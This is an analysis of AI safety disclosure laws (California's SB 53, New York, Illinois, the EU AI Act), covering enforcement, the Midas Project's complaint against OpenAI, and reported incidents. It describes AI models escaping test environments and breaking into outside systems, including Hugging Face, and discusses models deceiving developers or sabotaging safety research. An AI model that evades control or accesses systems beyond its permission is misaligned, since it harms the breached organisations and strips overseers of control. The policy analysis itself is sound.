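An "operation" is a single calculation during training, and the American count includes later fine-tuning. Whether New York City's hiring law applies depends on how a recruiter uses a score, which is harder for outsiders to check than a company's revenue. Companies don't always publish how much computing power they used, but New York and Illinois also require large developers to register with the state and will publish lists of registered developers. Canada has no such list for its algorithmic impact assessments.

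The American laws concern catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model acting in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

When a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue is about to release a new model, its framework must already describe how it handles ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased models. By the day of release, the company must also publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played. If its own staff use the model, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks every three months, or on another reasonable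 schedule that it chooses. In New York, the state office must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice whose safety and security chapter sets out how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

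### What legal force restored

The first gain is that an outside body has some power over the company. Nobody outside Anthropic could stop it from narrowing its security standard a week before it had to meet that standard. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. A developer can defend a false statement by showing that it spoke reasonably and in good faith, but the Act does not extend that defence to breaking the framework.

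The second gain is information. Companies must publish a reason for any material change to the framework within 30 days of making it, and they must describe and justify any redactions. California also protects certain safety staff who report dangers or violations to the authorities, and requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. New York's amendment has no comparable whistleblower section.

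This outside check is weaker than the one that made environmental impact statements effective. Local residents and campaign groups brought most of the lawsuits under the National Environmental Policy Act, often against the government's wishes. In California, New York and Illinois, only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. If that official lacks the staff or political will to sue, a watchdog with good evidence of a violation can only publish the evidence.

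### What it left out

None of the three state laws requires a model to be safe. A company could set its thresholds so high that no model ever crosses them, describe them accurately, and comply. American environmental law has the same limit, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Methow Valley*, so the weakness is partly inherited from disclosure laws in general. But it was also a choice in California and New York, where legislators considered a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and dropped it.

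The EU comes closer to requiring safety. Under its law, developers must reduce systemic risks, and signatories of the code promise not to proceed unless they judge the remaining risk acceptable. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A British nuclear operator also argues that its plant is safe enough, but a regulator has to agree.

California and New York don't require outside review. A company's safety framework in those states must explain how the company uses third parties to assess risk, and a company that rarely uses them can truthfully say so. The EU code asks for independent evaluators but makes exceptions, such as when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

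Illinois is the first state to require an independent yearly audit of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and must explain each way the developer has departed from the law. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would have barred the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and barred the developer from making payment depend on the result. It would also have given the auditor access to unredacted documents.

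These are better protections than New York City gave its hiring audits. But the Illinois auditor examines whether a company has followed the law and has good internal controls, not whether its models are safe. A company with a weak framework and excellent records could pass, as Michael Power's account of auditing would predict.

### A reason to promise less

Under these laws, a precise promise is riskier for a company to make than a vague one. If one company writes that it will stop training any model that passes a certain test, another writes that it will "consider appropriate measures", and both keep training models that pass, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Companies can't leave out a required topic, but they can cover it in a sentence that commits them to very little.

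A company that regrets a promise can also amend it. SB 53 requires the company to publish the new version and its reasons, but nobody has to approve them. Publication is useful because it makes changes visible, but a careful lawyer would still advise a company against making a promise it might regret.

The fines alone give large companies only a small reason to write less. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005%, while the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million. The threat of a public lawsuit probably matters more, particularly to a company about to sell shares.

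Anthropic's response fits this prediction, but not perfectly. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This let it remove its general commitment to pause from the voluntary policy in February 2026 without changing the compliance framework.

Having two documents is reasonable in some respects. A company that tries out difficult goals in public will sometimes miss them, and it might stop publishing them if every goal became a legal duty. But readers have to compare two long policies to find out which promises the state can enforce. The more ambitious policy, which gets most of the public attention, may be less enforceable.

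The separation may not hold up in court. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that description too, so the attorney general could argue that Anthropic is liable for both. SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, wherever a developer makes them.

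New York's law is the best attempt to prevent vagueness. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the duty to describe safety plans in detail among the protections that go beyond California's. The new office can write rules to implement the law, and these might define how much detail is enough. It has not yet been able to use this power on a published framework, because the law takes effect in January 2027.

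### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

OpenAI also has two documents, and they led to the most serious public accusation so far under SB 53. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI committed to assess every new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each model would receive a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

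In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing risk tiers for any of them. It had instead tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyberattacks. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not cover loss of control. The public had more reason to ask about this danger than any other, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July.

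OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices match particular legal requirements.

This reply is plausible for cyberattacks and weapons, since OpenAI tested for both and published the results under different labels. It is much weaker for loss of control if the older framework has no such category. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework and their results. If OpenAI never assigned them, it seems not to have followed its own procedure.

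The attorney general is not publicly known to have acted on the complaint, so no court has interpreted the duty. Even if the state won completely, OpenAI would pay little. The fine would be at most $3 million for three violations, or $12 million if a court counted each of the four missing ratings for each of the three models as a separate violation. The Act does not explain how to count violations.

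The case complicates the idea that liability leads companies to write less, because OpenAI promised more about loss of control in its legal document than in its voluntary one. The EU's code requires signatories to assess the same four dangers, so OpenAI probably had European law in mind as well. If so, California can now enforce a promise about harmful manipulation that SB 53 did not require, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation. Companies seem to write down what a law specifically requires, which is a good argument for specific requirements.

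The allegation was also possible only because OpenAI had published its framework and the reports on its models. The Midas Project could compare them without leaked documents or inside access. Snap's inadequate assessments of its chatbot, by contrast, came to light only after a regulator demanded them.

### The July break-in and OpenAI's request

California's incident-reporting rules did not cover the most important incident of the year, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

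The reason is in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

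The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Only the last part of the definition could have applied, and a company can dispute nearly every element of that part. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their much shorter deadlines of 72 hours would not have helped. A rule that requires a report only after somebody is hurt provides little warning, whereas aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses.

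On August 21 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

The proposal would close the gap that became clear in July. It is also narrow, because it describes almost exactly the accident OpenAI had just had. It would not cover a model that secretly sabotaged its developer's safety research unless the model also attacked someone else. It would give the state more information about models in training, but not the power to stop a training run.

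### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The Commission gained much stronger powers on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the evaluation unit had roughly one employee for each company. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that the companies should "get their house in order" and that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht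 KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about its model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. No American state has yet publicly tested a developer's account in this way. The Commission is not publicly known to have fined a developer or restricted a model.

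Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. In 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the legal commentator Zhang Ying points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model that is still being tested. But the Act also requires developers to notify the Commission soon after they know that a model will reach the computing threshold, which can happen long before release. This suggests that lawmakers wanted some oversight during development.

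Lawmakers in both the United States and Europe tied most of the duties to the release of a product. This is a weakness because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. Environmental law applies to a dam before construction because the builder needs a permit first, but an AI developer needs no permit to begin training.

### How good are the frameworks?

A duty to follow a framework is only as useful as the framework. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the voluntary frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000, a general standard, and others for AI and medical devices. The Oxford-led study described the differences at each stage of risk management without giving scores.

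The largest difference is in how much risk is acceptable. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one per 114,000 years of continuous flight. AI companies usually define a threshold by a capability a model might have. They rarely explain how likely a catastrophe would be at that threshold, or whether the "high" level for one danger is as risky as the "high" level for another.

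An organisation following the standards also has to search systematically for things that could go wrong. Most of the frameworks begin with a fixed list of dangers, so a company can follow its framework and still miss a danger that is not on the list. Students who filled in algorithmic impact assessments had the same problem when their forms did not mention children.

AI companies, however, have developed useful practices that the older, general standards rarely include, such as a quick early test that triggers a fuller one, and stress tests by outsiders. The standards are also abstract, and committees may take five years to revise them. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the rigour of the standards with the companies' newer methods. SB 53 encourages this only weakly, because companies must describe how they incorporate national and international standards but need not meet any particular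 one.

In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or defined a capability at which they would pause development.

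These grades measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. They are also not fully independent of the Oxford comparison, since several of its authors work at SaferAI. Still, both groups found that companies don't connect their thresholds to an explicit level of risk. Their criteria also reward companies for making precise commitments, which the new laws discourage by making such commitments legally riskier.

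### Evidence for later rules, or legalised self-regulation

Supporters of SB 53 don't present it as a complete system of regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026 with Scott Singer as lead writer, warns that lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious danger. The report treats SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules. Companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence because they know most about the technology, and the government checks their claims.

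This is much like Andrew Selbst's argument that an impact assessment can be worthwhile for its records even when it doesn't change a product. The report also acknowledges that the law needs to expand. It calls for California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can automate AI research.

Critics doubt the "verify" half of the slogan. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance and will rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. On this view, California has written self-regulation into law, since companies write the rules, test themselves against them and report the results. This is close to the worst case that Moss, Singh and colleagues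 described in 2021.

The events of 2026 support what the critics said about checking. A nonprofit found the apparent gap in OpenAI's reports, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in. SB 53 gives California's officials no routine power to test a model or inspect a laboratory. It does require companies to keep the unredacted versions of their documents for five years, which would help in an investigation.

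The defence is stronger on evidence, because publishing OpenAI's promises made them easier to compare with its conduct. But much of the most useful information, including incident reports and summaries of the risk from internal use, is exempt from California's public records law. Officials who advise on the next law may learn from it, but outside researchers can't use it to check whether the current one works.

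The Carnegie report is the work of people who know the field well, some of whom have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One now works at the California office that receives the incident reports, another is at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. This shows how the same small group of experts can end up designing, applying and following the rules, though it is no reason to dismiss the report's argument.

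Laws that require published safety frameworks are spreading before anyone knows how well they work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such laws, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three that have passed. The federal government has opposed state regulation of advanced AI and could still override it. SB 53 itself gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.

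Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and the governor on critical safety incidents, in anonymous and aggregated form. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems. If the first report contains few incidents or none, the most likely explanation will be the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and legislators will have their first evidence about what to change.
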